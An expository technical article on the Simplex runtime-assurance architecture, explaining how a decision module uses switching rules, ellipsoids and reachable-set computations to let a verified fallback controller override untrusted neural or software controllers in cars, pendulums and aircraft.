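# The Simplex architecture and real-time reachability: runtime assurance for learned controllers

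## Controllers, reachable sets and the three parts of a Simplex system

The Simplex architecture builds a control system from two controllers. One performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The other is simpler, has been proved safe, and takes over when the first is about to cause an accident. Lui Sha's group developed the design in the 1990s, and engineers have since applied it to aircraft, industrial equipment, mobile robots and small cars. It belongs to a family of methods called runtime assurance, which keep a system safe by monitoring it in operation and overriding its untrusted parts.

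Much of the current interest comes from neural networks. A network can learn to steer a car round a track without hitting anything in trials, yet nobody may be able to prove that it won't crash on the next lap. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, observe that deep learning performs outstandingly but falls short of strict industrial standards of trustworthiness. In commercial aviation, for example, designers must show that the aircraft stays safe under any failure that is not "extremely improbable", which means a probability of about one in a billion flight hours, according to Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. No practical number of test runs can show that failures are that rare, and neural controllers are often too complex for a rigorous guarantee by other means.

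Even small networks have this problem. *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, by Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, describes a one-tenth-scale car. One of its controllers is a network that takes in nine distances, measured by a lidar (a laser range-finder) at fixed angles from 90 degrees left to 90 degrees right, and outputs a steering angle. It has two layers of 64 artificial neurons each and fewer than 5,000 adjustable weights. A second network computes a steering angle from a camera image. Both learned by imitating an ordinary path-tracking controller on a track without obstacles, so neither had any practice steering around them. An engineer who inspected the weights would not find a rule such as "turn before the wall".

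### A car approaching a wall

Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant. They describe it by a state, which is a list of numbers such as position and speed, and by differential equations, which give the rate at which each of those numbers changes. Hobbs and colleagues use a car driving straight at a wall. Let x₁ be its position, with the wall at zero and the car on the negative side, let x₂ be its speed towards the wall, and let u be the acceleration that the controller commands:

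x₁′ = x₂,  x₂′ = u,  with u between −1 and 1.

In the first equation, speed is the rate of change of position, and in the second, the command u is the rate of change of speed. With distance in metres and time in seconds, u = −1 is full braking, which reduces the speed by one metre per second every second. A car that can also turn needs more state variables (position in the plane, heading and speed) and a second command for steering.

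A digital controller repeatedly reads the sensors, computes a command and holds that command until the next reading. The time between readings is the control period, which is a twentieth of a second on Musau's small car.

Safety means that the state never enters a given unsafe set. For the car, this set contains the states with x₁ above zero, where it has driven into the wall. The controller must do more than check that the car is outside the unsafe set now, because a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour is still outside it, but no command can prevent a crash. With full braking, a car at speed v stops after v seconds and travels v²/2 metres, so from a distance d it can stop before the wall only if v is at most √(2d). At eight metres, the limit is four metres per second.

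A controller's recoverable region is the set of states from which it is guaranteed to keep the plant safe. The region depends on the controller as well as the plant. If the car's emergency routine brakes half as hard, the stopping distance doubles and the speed limit eight metres from the wall drops from 4 to about 2.8 metres per second, even though the car and wall are the same.

### The three parts

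A Simplex system has an untrusted controller, a fallback controller and a decision module. The untrusted controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe; papers also call it the complex, advanced or primary controller. The fallback controller, also called the safety, baseline or high-assurance controller, is simple enough to analyse. In every control period, the decision module tests a condition, called the switching rule, to choose which controller drives the plant. It may also return control to the untrusted controller once the danger has passed. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), the module can switch in both directions between a high-assurance path tracker and one trained by reinforcement learning.

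Stanley Bak, who worked on Simplex systems at the University of Illinois and then at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, compared them to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) retell the comparison in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, where the capricious student may drive for as long as the instructor is able to step in. The comparison illustrates the division of labour well and shows that the difficulty lies in deciding when to take over. An instructor judges the last possible moment by experience, but the decision module needs a rule that a computer can evaluate within a fraction of a second, and the safety of the whole car depends on that rule being right.

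*Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability*, a June 2014 talk by Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2014), describes the best rule in two steps. The decision module predicts the next state under the command that the untrusted controller has just issued, then checks whether the fallback controller could recover from there. Take the car at 8 metres from the wall and 3.9 metres per second, with full braking as the fallback and a control period of 0.1 seconds. If the untrusted controller commands it to coast, the car ends the period 7.61 metres from the wall and needs 7.605 metres to stop, so the decision module can allow the command. If the command is full acceleration, the car ends the period 7.605 metres from the wall at 4 metres per second and needs 8 metres to stop. The decision module has to reject that command and brake at once, while the car can still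 stop in time.

The safety argument proceeds by induction over periods. The plant starts in a recoverable state. The module passes a command only if the plant stays clear of the unsafe set during the coming period and is still recoverable at the end of it. Otherwise the fallback controller acts, which by definition keeps the plant safe when it starts in a recoverable state. The argument doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works, so it holds for a neural network of any size or a newly installed version. It does assume that the prediction is correct, that the module finishes its test on time and that the fallback controller behaves as proved.

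### Two aims that conflict

In *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015) give the decision module two jobs. It must guarantee that the plant never enters an unsafe state, and it should use the untrusted controller as much as possible. The first job is easy on its own (one of the slides from 2014 reads "Safe design is easy!") because the decision module could leave the fallback controller in charge permanently. For example, a car whose fallback is full braking would never hit a wall, but it would also never go anywhere.

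In this literature, conservatism means overriding the untrusted controller when safety does not require it, and most of the technical work on Simplex systems aims to reduce it. Conservatism can reduce performance, and when people are involved, it may also lead them to switch the system off. F-16 fighters carry a runtime assurance system called Auto GCAS, which treats the pilot as the untrusted controller and rolls the aircraft level and pulls up when it is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 it recovered a student pilot who had passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that during the system's development, one pilot said a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The engineers' first requirement for this collision avoidance system was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and preventing collisions came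 third.

The relative harm of false alarms and missed detections depends on the system. An elevator door that reopens when nobody is there is a small nuisance compared with one that closes on a passenger. A Simplex design with a proof rules out missed detections, under its assumptions, and then tries to keep false alarms few.

### Reachable sets

The recoverable region has an exact formula in the example of the car and the wall, but not for most plants. Most plants also have imprecise sensors and are disturbed by things like wind or a slippery floor. The decision module therefore has to account for many possible futures. These are described by the reachable set, which contains every state the plant can be in over a given time, for all allowed starting states, inputs and disturbances.

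Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, define it as follows. The plant obeys x′(t) = f(x(t), w(t)), where w is an outside influence that can take any value in a bounded set W. Write ξ(t, x₀, w) for the state at time t when the plant starts at x₀ and the influence follows the course w. Then, for a set X₀ of possible starting states, the reachable set at time t is

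Reachₜ(X₀) = { ξ(t, x₀, w) : x₀ in X₀, and w(s) in W for all s from 0 to t },

and the reachable set over the interval from 0 to T is the union of these sets for all t in the interval. T is the horizon. If the reachable set over the interval has no state in common with the unsafe set, the plant is safe up to the horizon. For safety beyond it, the plant must also end in a place where the fallback controller can keep it indefinitely. For a car, standing still clear of obstacles will usually do.

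Computing the exact set is rarely possible. For many types of system, it is undecidable whether a state is reachable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question in a finite number of steps for every case. Musau and colleagues note that even for linear systems, whose equations contain only sums and fixed multiples of the variables, an exact computation needs matrices with a special structure. The reachable set of a nonlinear plant can also have a curved shape that is awkward to store.

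Switching also makes reachable sets harder to compute. A system that combines continuous motion with jumps between discrete modes is called a hybrid system. In a room with a thermostat, for example, the temperature follows one law while the heater is on and another while it is off, and crossing a threshold triggers the change. A Simplex system is also hybrid, because the plant follows one set of equations under the untrusted controller and another under the fallback, and the switching rule triggers the jump. Since the time of a jump is not known in advance, a set of states can split into parts that switch at different times, and the number of parts to track may grow exponentially. Althoff and colleagues point out that reachability is undecidable even for hybrid systems in which every variable changes at a constant rate within each mode.

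So programs compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly more. If this larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the reachable set, so the check cannot miss a danger that the model contains. If the larger set does contain unsafe states, the alarm may still be false, because those may be states that the program added and the plant can never reach.

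The braking car, for example, takes about 7.6 metres to stop from 3.9 metres per second, so it stops short of a wall eight metres away. Suppose a program calculates the stopping distance in one-second steps and, to avoid underestimating it, assumes the car travels through each step at the speed it had when the step began. The program gets 9.6 metres and reports a possible crash. Half-second steps give 8.6 metres and quarter-second steps give 8.1, so the false alarm persists. Steps of an eighth of a second give 7.85 metres, which removes the false alarm but requires 32 steps of computation instead of four. The algorithm that Bak and his colleagues published in 2014 manages this trade-off between computing time and accuracy while the plant is running.

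None of those bounds protects the car if the equations are wrong. If a wet floor reduces full braking from 1 to 0.9, the car needs 8.45 metres to stop and hits the wall, even though the program with the finest steps had classified it as safe. The designer can guard against this by letting the braking strength in the model vary between 0.9 and 1, as part of the disturbance w. The over-approximation then includes the crash, and the decision module switches earlier, which is conservative on a dry floor.

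### Why simulation is not enough

A reachable set covers all the starting states and disturbances that the model allows, at every moment in the period being checked. Simulating the car many times to see whether it ever crashes may seem simpler, but each simulation follows only one starting state and one sequence of disturbances, and it records the state only at separate instants.

An emergency brake that nobody has analysed together with the plant is no substitute for a fallback controller with a proof. Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013) describe the example of Alice, a driverless van that a Caltech-led team entered in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Alice had completed more than 300 miles of autonomous test-driving and hours of simulation before it began to stutter in the middle of a busy intersection. The cause was an interaction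 between two protective mechanisms, each of which had passed its own tests. One braked the van whenever it strayed too far from its planned path. The other protected the steering gear by limiting how fast the wheels could turn at low speed. In a sharp left turn the van could not follow its path, so it braked. At the lower speed the planner produced an even sharper turn, which the van was even less able to follow, and the cycle repeated until the van was close to a collision. The organisers disqualified it.

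More simulation is of limited help because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Bak and colleagues calculated that mapping the recoverable region of a plant with eleven variables, using 100 values of each, would require 10²² simulations. At one microsecond each, these would take 317 million years. A year of computing would allow about 17 values per variable, or roughly one every 20 degrees for an angle, and the real state would nearly always lie between the tested points.

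## The original Simplex design and its ellipsoid switching rule, 1990s to 2001

Simplex began as a way to upgrade the control program of a running plant without having to trust the new version. Lui Sha and his colleagues developed it in the early 1990s at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which the US Department of Defense funds.

### Upgrading a plant that cannot stop

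Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory whose research department had improved yield and quality on a pilot plant. The improvement required a minor software change, but the technician who wrote the control programs had left the company, and the last attempt to modify them had stopped the whole process and cost thousands of dollars. The line manager persuaded management not to install the improvement.

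The usual protection against computer failure made upgrades even harder. Engineers ran copies of one program on several computers and used the majority output, which guards against broken hardware but not against a bug that every copy contains. Sha and colleagues describe an "upgrade paradox" in such systems. If engineers install a new version on one computer out of three, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect, however good it is. If they install it on two, those two outvote the old version even when a bug makes their output wrong.

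Their solution was analytic redundancy, in which two controllers may give different outputs as long as both satisfy the same requirements. An airliner's oxygen masks are analytically redundant to its pressurised air system, because either can keep the passengers alive. Analytically redundant computers can't check one another by comparing outputs, so they check the state of the plant instead. Sha and colleagues divided the plant's states into operational states, mishap states (which involve damage or injury) and the hazardous states in between. A new controller could issue unfamiliar commands as long as the plant stayed within the specified limits.

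During an upgrade, the new program started alongside the old one and received live sensor data, but the system ignored its commands until they had settled. The system then connected the new program to the plant and shut down the old one. A separate safety unit held the fallback controller and relayed all of the new program's communication with the outside. The operating system could give the safety unit a higher priority, so that a new program stuck in a loop could not use up the processor time the fallback needed.

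The group demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod hinged to a cart that has to keep moving along a track to hold the rod upright. A personal computer ran the controller, and audience members rewrote the controller during the demonstration, adding any bugs they chose. A second prototype used three computers, one in control and two monitoring it. The monitors replaced the controlling computer within two of the longest sampling periods after they could detect a violation, and this worked even against someone with full administrative access to that computer.

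In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) next applied the design to an industrial process, plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, which is a standard step in making semiconductors. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes other prototypes that controlled an F-16 and a model submarine, which was a capsule that slid up and down a rod in a five-foot water tank. The submarine's fallback controller was robust but performed poorly, while its untrusted controller performed better but sometimes issued faulty commands.

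### Sha's argument for a simple core

By 2001 Sha had moved to the University of Illinois and had a general argument for the design. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that diversity makes software robust. Supporters of diversity have several teams write the same program independently, hoping they will make different mistakes. Opponents would spend the whole budget on getting one version right.

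Sha compared these policies with a small model. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on his own, gives its three postulates: complexity breeds bugs, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first, and every budget is finite. A formula that fits them is

R = e^(−kCt/E),

where R is the probability that a program runs for a time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. Because the budget is finite, three teams get a third of the effort each.

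If kCt is 1 and the budget is 10 units of effort, a single version works with probability e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent. If three versions share the budget equally, each works with probability r = e^(−0.3), or 74 per cent. At least two of them work with probability 3r² − 2r³, or 83 per cent, so voting does worse than the single version. Foo, in slides also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, reports the conclusion that one version nearly always does better.

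When the budget is large, however, the formula favours voting. With 100 units, the single version fails in about 1 per cent of missions and the voting trio in about 0.26 per cent. The two policies break even at around 22 units, where a single version works about 96 per cent of the time. Safety-critical software has to be much more reliable than that, so the case against voting depends mostly on whether the versions fail independently, as the calculation assumes. Foo notes that no method can assure independence and that DO-178B, the aviation software guidance, discourages the technique. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000) that in the known experiments diverse software was on average more reliable than a single version.

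Sha's proposal doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute. He argued that reliability comes from a simple core that secures the critical functions, whatever the degree of diversity around it. The model shows the benefit of simplicity in a recovery block, a program that tries one alternative, tests the result and turns to another if the test fails. If 10 units of effort are split equally between two equally complex alternatives, each works with probability 82 per cent, and with a perfect test the pair fails 3.3 per cent of the time. If the second alternative is ten times simpler, it works with probability 98 per cent and the pair fails only 0.36 per cent of the time.

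The course slides illustrate the idea with a student, Joe, who must write a program that sorts a list. He gets an A if it is correct and fast, a B if it is correct but slow and an F if it is wrong. He can certainly write bubble sort, which takes on the order of n² steps for n items. Quick sort takes on the order of n log n steps, but he has only an even chance of getting it right. In Foo's version of the solution, the program runs quick sort and passes the result to bubble sort. If the list is already in order, bubble sort confirms this in a single pass, and if not, it sorts the list slowly. Joe therefore gets at least a B, provided that a faulty quick sort only misplaces items without losing any.

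Most software is difficult to test perfectly, since checking an answer can be as hard as computing it. A controller's mistakes, however, affect the position and speed of the physical object it controls. The decision module can therefore judge the untrusted controller by the state of that object, called the plant, without examining the controller's code. The fallback controller cannot reset a falling pendulum to an earlier state, so it has to recover the pendulum from its current state, which software engineers call forward recovery.

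Under Sha's division of labour, the fallback would be a well-understood classical controller running on a plain operating system and fault-tolerant hardware. The untrusted side could use commercial software and methods that are difficult to verify, among which Foo already lists neural networks. The Boeing 777 had a comparable arrangement, with a sophisticated new flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's.

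### The one-period switching condition

All this depends on switching in time. Let S be the set of admissible states, those that violate no limit on the plant.

Write φ(t, x) for the state t seconds after the fallback controller takes over at state x. In symbols, the recoverable region is

R = { x : φ(t, x) is in S for all t ≥ 0 }.

If there are disturbances, the condition must hold for every disturbance the model allows. Sha also required the fallback to return the plant to its set-point, the state the operator wants. Once the fallback takes over from a state in R, the plant stays in R, because the rest of a safe trajectory is also safe.

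Between one test and the next, the untrusted controller's command moves the plant. Let T be the length of the control period, U the set of commands that the actuator can carry out, and ψ(t, x, u) the state after t seconds from x with the command u held constant. The untrusted controller may drive only from states in

G = { x : for every u in U, ψ(t, x, u) is in S for 0 ≤ t ≤ T, and ψ(T, x, u) is in R }.

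The fallback must still be able to recover after one more period under any possible command. Bak's "best" rule tests only the command that the untrusted controller has just issued. The original design covered every possible command because engineers computed the region before the plant ran, when they could not know which command would come. Because the region is fixed, the decision module only has to check whether the current state lies inside it.

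Take a car that approaches a wall at 1.5 m/s. Its fallback controller brakes at 1.5 m/s², the untrusted controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the control period is 0.05 seconds. From 1.5 m/s the car needs 1.5²/(2 × 1.5) = 0.75 metres to stop. The worst command is full acceleration, and its effect over one period is as follows:

- Speed at the end of the period: 1.5 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.6 m/s.
- Distance covered in the period: 1.5 × 0.05 + ½ × 2 × 0.05² = 0.0775 metres.
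- Stopping distance from the new speed: 1.6²/(2 × 1.5) = 0.8533 metres.
- Distance needed in total: 0.0775 + 0.8533 = 0.9308 metres.

The decision module therefore has to brake if the car is closer than about 0.93 metres to the wall. If it used the bare stopping distance of 0.75 metres instead, it would let the untrusted controller continue at 0.80 metres. After one period of full acceleration, the car would be 0.7225 metres from the wall but would need 0.8533 metres to stop, so it would hit the wall at about 0.63 m/s even with full braking.

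For a speed v, a braking rate b and a greatest acceleration a, the general condition on the distance d is

d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b).

More than half of the extra 0.18 metres comes from the higher speed at which braking would begin. A longer period makes the margin larger, and with T = 0.1 seconds the car has to brake at 1.12 metres. Because the rule covers every command, it intervenes sooner than some commands require. If the untrusted controller commands the car to coast, the car needs 0.075 + 0.75 = 0.825 metres, and the rule intervenes about 11 centimetres before that point.

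### An ellipsoid that the plant cannot leave

The pendulum has no such convenient formula. Its state has four variables: the cart's position and speed, and the rod's angle and angular velocity. Seto and Sha analysed the pendulum in a 1999 report from the Software Engineering Institute. Their method, which Bak and colleagues summarise, finds a fallback controller and a region for it together.

The method needs a linear plant, x′ = Ax + Bu, where the matrices A and B describe how the current state x and the command u determine the state's rate of change. A pendulum is nearly linear while its rod is close to upright. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018), for instance, suggests limiting the angle to 0.3 radians, about 17 degrees, either way. The paper writes each limit as aᵢᵀx ≤ 1, where aᵢ is a fixed list of numbers, so angle ≤ 0.3 becomes angle/0.3 ≤ 1. Together the limits enclose a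 solid with flat faces, and the task is to find the largest region inside it in which the fallback can hold the plant.

The fallback controller has the form u = Kx. Each command is a weighted sum of the state variables, and the matrix K, called the gain, contains the weights. The region is an ellipsoid, the set of states with xᵀPx ≤ 1, where P is a symmetric matrix that makes V(x) = xᵀPx positive everywhere except at the set-point, x = 0. Under the fallback, the plant follows x′ = (A + BK)x, and V changes at the rate

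V′ = xᵀ[(A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK)]x.

The design must meet two conditions. First, the matrix in square brackets must be negative definite, so that V′ is negative for every nonzero x. Second, every point of the ellipsoid must satisfy all the limits. The largest value of aᵢᵀx on the ellipsoid is the square root of aᵢᵀP⁻¹aᵢ, so this square root must be at most 1 for each i.

These conditions keep the plant in the ellipsoid. To leave, it would have to cross the surface where V = 1 and reach a state where V is larger, but V is falling at every point of that surface. Since the plant stays in the ellipsoid and no state there violates a limit, all of those states are recoverable. V also continues to fall inside the ellipsoid, so the plant approaches its set-point. A function that falls along every trajectory in this way is called a Lyapunov function.

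K and P are both unknown, and the first condition multiplies them together, which would make the search difficult. A change of variables removes the product. Let Q = P⁻¹ and Y = KQ. The conditions become

AQ + QAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ negative definite, and aᵢᵀQaᵢ ≤ 1 for every i,

and both are linear in Q and Y. Such a condition is a linear matrix inequality: it requires a matrix whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns to be positive or negative definite. Boyd, Balakrishnan and colleagues, in *Control System Analysis and Synthesis via Linear Matrix Inequalities*, explain that these problems are convex and that computers can solve them very efficiently. In a convex problem, a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. The volume of the ellipsoid grows with the determinant of Q, so the program looks for the largest determinant and then recovers the gain as K = YQ⁻¹.

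A cart without a rod is simple enough to check by hand. Let x₁ be its distance from the centre of a track, x₂ its speed and u its acceleration, and limit each of them to between −1 and 1 in metres and seconds. The fallback u = −x₁ − x₂ pushes the cart towards the centre and damps its motion. Take

V = (4/3)(x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂²).

Substituting x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = −x₁ − x₂ gives V′ = −V, so V shrinks by about 63 per cent every second. On the ellipse V ≤ 1, the distance, the speed and the commanded acceleration each have a maximum of 1.

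The ellipse is only a recoverable region, so the decision module must leave room inside it for one more period of any command. Bak and colleagues describe a buffer inside the ellipsoid for this purpose. For the cart with a period of 0.05 seconds, coasting can raise the square root of V by at most 3 per cent, and the command can add at most 0.059. Letting the untrusted controller drive only while V is at most 0.83 therefore keeps V below 1 at the end of the period. Crenshaw describes the same arrangement on the pendulum, with an outer stability envelope and a tighter restricted one. The untrusted controller drove until the pendulum left the restricted envelope, and then the fallback took over.

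The test needs very little computation. With four state variables, computing xᵀPx takes about twenty multiplications, which even 1990s processors could do in far less than a control period.

### The cost of an ellipsoid

According to Foo, Sha expected designers to give up some of the fallback controller's performance to make its stability region as large as possible, which would leave the untrusted controller plenty of room to operate. But the decision module can use only the part of that region inside the ellipsoid, which can be much smaller.

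The proof assumes that the actuator never saturates. A real motor has a maximum force, but the force given by the formula u = Kx grows as the state moves away from the set-point. The design therefore treats the motor's limit as another constraint and excludes every state in which the formula would exceed it. Many of the excluded states are recoverable. For example, if the cart is 0.4 metres from the centre and moving outwards at 0.9 m/s, the fallback formula gives an acceleration of −1.3, but the motor can deliver only −1. The cart still stops about 0.81 metres from the centre, within the one-metre limit, and returns. V is 1.77 at the start, so the decision module would have taken control much earlier.

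The ellipsoid's shape also excludes recoverable states. At the centre of the track, a cart moving at 0.9 m/s has V = 1.08, just outside the ellipse, although the motor can deliver the output the formula requires and full braking would stop the cart in about 0.4 metres. Because of both effects, the ellipse contains about 74 per cent of the states from which full braking could keep the cart within its limits.

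The loss from shape can grow quickly with the number of variables. Bak and colleagues compare a ball of radius 1 with the box that just encloses it:

| State variables | Volume of ball | Volume of box | Share of box filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.14 | 4 | 79% |
| 4 | 4.94 | 16 | 31% |
| 6 | 5.17 | 64 | 8% |
| 10 | 2.55 | 1,024 | 0.25% |

Stretching the box and the ball along the box's sides turns the ball into an ellipsoid and changes both volumes by the same factor, so the shares stay the same. The loss in practice is smaller than these figures, because a plant usually cannot recover from every state in the box. In the corners, several variables are at their limits at once, and a cart at the end of its track and moving outwards at full speed cannot be stopped in time. Still, almost all of a roughly box-shaped region in ten dimensions will lie outside any ellipsoid that fits in it.

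Engineers looked early on for shapes other than the ellipsoid. Ferreira and Krogh (1998), in *Switching Controllers Based on Neural Networks Estimates of Stability Regions*, trained neural networks to estimate stability regions and used the estimates in a Simplex switching rule to control the depth of a submerged vessel. They gave sufficient conditions for stability, but their switching rule depended on a learned component. Later designs describe the region with barrier certificates, which are similar to Lyapunov functions but allow more varied shapes, or let the plant leave the ellipsoid when a run-time computation proves that it will return.

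A better-shaped ellipsoid does not help if the plant changes. Wang and colleagues give the example of damaged wheels that increase friction on the pendulum's cart. The matrix A then no longer describes the plant, and V may rise where it was proved to fall. Their design estimates the mismatch between model and plant during operation and switches to a more robust fallback when the estimate passes a threshold, even if the state is still in the ellipsoid. The design assumes that the sensors and actuators work. Crenshaw notes that the original pendulum system also had no protection against a faulty sensor, because the decision module would have tested a state that the pendulum was not in.

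## Stanley Bak's work at Illinois: hardware isolation and offline reachability, 2009 to 2013

A correct switching rule protects the plant only if the computer evaluates it in every control period. Many early Simplex systems ran the untrusted controller, the fallback controller and the decision module on one processor, under one operating system. The operating system could stop a faulty controller from using up the processor's time, but nothing protected the plant if the operating system failed. Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues point out in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) that an operating system crash can also stop the fallback controller and the decision module, and the proof of safety then no longer applies.

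Stanley Bak worked on this problem as a student at the University of Illinois, where he completed a master's thesis in 2009 and a doctorate in 2013. He also looked for ways to compute switching rules for plants unsuited to the ellipsoid method.

### Moving the trusted parts to separate hardware

Even a modest embedded controller may include a multitasking kernel, network software and open-source libraries, which makes its operating system hard to verify. In *The System-Level Simplex Architecture for Improved Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) removed the need to trust that software by moving the fallback controller and the decision module to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be configured for a particular task. The untrusted controller stayed on an ordinary microprocessor. The trusted parts run as separate circuits and do not depend on the microprocessor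 or its operating system.

The untrusted controller's commands have to pass through the FPGA to reach the plant. If the microprocessor sends a dangerous command, the decision module rejects it, and if it sends nothing because its operating system has crashed, the FPGA can still supply the fallback's command. Engineers call such a system fail-operational because it keeps working after a fault instead of shutting down. The design covers faults in the control program, the operating system, the middleware (the software layer between the two) and the microprocessor, but not a broken sensor or motor, a fault in the FPGA or an error in the equations behind the switching rule.

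Engineers can also introduce errors when they translate a design into circuits by hand, so Bak and colleagues automated much of that work. Their tools build and check a description of the system in AADL, a language for embedded architectures, and generate the hardware code in VHDL, a language for describing circuits.

They tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a cardiac pacemaker. On the pendulum, they deliberately introduced faults into the control software and the operating system, and the design withstood them. For the pacemaker, they compared the safety guarantees with those of a previous-generation device. Fail-operational behaviour matters in a pacemaker because a patient who depends on one needs it to keep pacing the heart after a software fault.

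The same separation protects against attackers. Mohan, Bak and colleagues wrote *S3A* (2012) in response to Stuxnet, a worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers. In one case, a motor normally ran at 807 to 1,210 hertz, but Stuxnet ran it at 1,410 hertz and then at 2 hertz, and hid the change from the operators. Malware that takes over the microprocessor in a system-level Simplex design can send any command, but the decision module treats its commands like any others from an untrusted controller.

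Mohan and colleagues added a second test that can detect an intruder before the plant's state looks suspicious. Control programs usually do the same work in every period, with a predictable running time. The FPGA measures the running time and switches to the fallback if it is not as expected. On an inverted pendulum, the test detected intrusions that changed the running time by as little as 0.6 microseconds. An attacker who imitates the timing must still pass the original test of the plant's state. The protection depends on the assumption that only authorised engineers can access the FPGA.

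### Switching rules from a finite model

Hardware isolation ensures that the decision module runs, but a designer still has to find its decision rule. Earlier work relied on Lyapunov functions, which can be hard to find for a plant that switches between operating modes. Bak, Greer and Mitra (2010), in *Hybrid Cyberphysical System Verification with Simplex Using Discrete Abstractions*, replaced that search with an automatic method based on a finite model of the plant.

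A discrete abstraction divides the plant's states into cells and records which cells the plant could enter next from each one. A model checker, a program that explores every path through a finite model, can then find the cells from which some path leads to an accident. The model is an over-approximation. It contains every motion that the equations allow, but it may also contain paths that the plant could never follow, and these make the rule conservative.

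Suppose a vehicle is approaching a wall and its fallback controller brakes at 1 m/s². Each cell in the model covers one metre of distance and 1 m/s of speed, and each step lasts one second. A vehicle travelling at 3 to 4 m/s covers up to 3.5 metres in the first second of braking, so it can end four cells closer to the wall if it starts at the edge of its cell nearest the wall. Over the next three seconds it can move another three cells, then two, then one. The model therefore classifies the fallback as safe only from ten metres or more, although a vehicle at 4 m/s needs only eight metres to stop.

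Cells half a metre long reduce the required distance to eight metres. A vehicle at 3.1 m/s needs only 4.8 metres, but the model still requires eight because it groups that vehicle with one at nearly 4 m/s. Narrower speed cells would reduce this error but add more cells to check.

Bak, Greer and Mitra worked with John Deere to apply their method to an off-road vehicle. They used it to create the vehicle's decision module and proved that the module's decisions were correct and timely. Bak's master's thesis, *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (2009), connects this kind of proof with the hardware design. In its industrial case study, model checking helped create and verify the decision logic, and the result was verified VHDL code.

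### Forward and backward reachability

Programs that compute reachable sets can also derive a switching rule directly from the plant's differential equations, working either forwards from a given state of the plant or backwards from the unsafe states.

For the forward formulation, let C(x, t) be the set of states in which the plant can be t seconds after it leaves state x under the untrusted controller. Let F(X, t) be the corresponding set when the fallback controller takes over somewhere in a set X. With a control period of length T, the untrusted controller may drive from x if

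C(x, t) contains no unsafe state for 0 ≤ t ≤ T, and F(C(x, T), t) contains no unsafe state for any t ≥ 0.

This is the one-period condition of the original design, written with reachable sets.

The backward formulation starts with the unsafe states and runs the equations in reverse:

1. Find the set B of all states from which the plant could reach an unsafe state while the fallback is in control.
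2. Find all states from which the untrusted controller could take the plant into an unsafe state during the next period, or into B by the end of it.

The decision module must switch in any state found in the second step. The untrusted controller may drive from all the others.

For the car in the earlier example, which brakes at 1.5 m/s², B contains every state in which the distance to the wall is less than v²/3, where v is the speed. Going back one period from the edge of B gives a switching distance of 0.93 metres at 1.5 m/s, the same as the forward calculation.

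In exact arithmetic the two formulations agree, but they suit different uses. A forward computation checks one starting state, or a small set of them, so the designer must repeat it many times to map the whole region. A backward computation produces the whole region at once, but the designer then has to store it. Errors may also grow faster in a backward computation, because nearby trajectories that converge under a stabilising fallback move apart in reverse.

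Bak, Karthik Manamcheri, Mitra and Marco Caccamo turned to offline reachability in a 2011 paper, *Sandboxing Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems*. Cyber-physical systems are those in which computers control physical machinery. In ordinary computing, a sandbox confines a program so that its faults cannot damage anything outside. In the paper, the fallback and the decision module form the sandbox. In 2016, Bak and colleagues described offline hybrid reachability as one of two earlier ways to define the switching rule. The other was optimisation of the kind that produces the ellipsoid.

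### Safety and cost in the 2013 dissertation

Bak's doctoral research covered more than Simplex. *Verifiable COTS-based cyber-physical systems* (Bak, 2013) addresses safety and cost, two obstacles to the wide use of such systems. COTS stands for "commercial off-the-shelf", ordinary components that anyone can buy.

The safety half has two levels. At the upper level, a filter checks the commands that a distributed system, such as a fleet of autonomous farm vehicles, issues to its members, and blocks those that could violate a safety property of the whole fleet. The filter can guarantee that property only if each vehicle's controller behaves as assumed, for instance by keeping the vehicle within a given distance of its assigned path. At the lower level, the Simplex part of the dissertation ensures this behavior for each vehicle, even when its control software contains bugs.

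The half about cost concerns commodity hardware. An F-16 is unstable without computer control and needs corrections dozens of times a second, but most commodity computers don't guarantee when a calculation will finish. Custom components that do are extremely expensive. Bak identified unpredictable interference in memory as the main problem. When a network card or another processor core uses the shared memory, a control program has to wait for a varying length of time.

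The dissertation offers methods to reduce interference from peripherals and from other cores. It covers the real-time bridge, a hardware component. Betti, whose doctoral thesis also deals with commodity hardware, says the bridge makes peripherals use the shared bus at different times. Although this work does not address switching rules, it is relevant to Simplex because every Simplex proof assumes that the decision module finishes its test before the deadline.

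### Why offline computation did not scale

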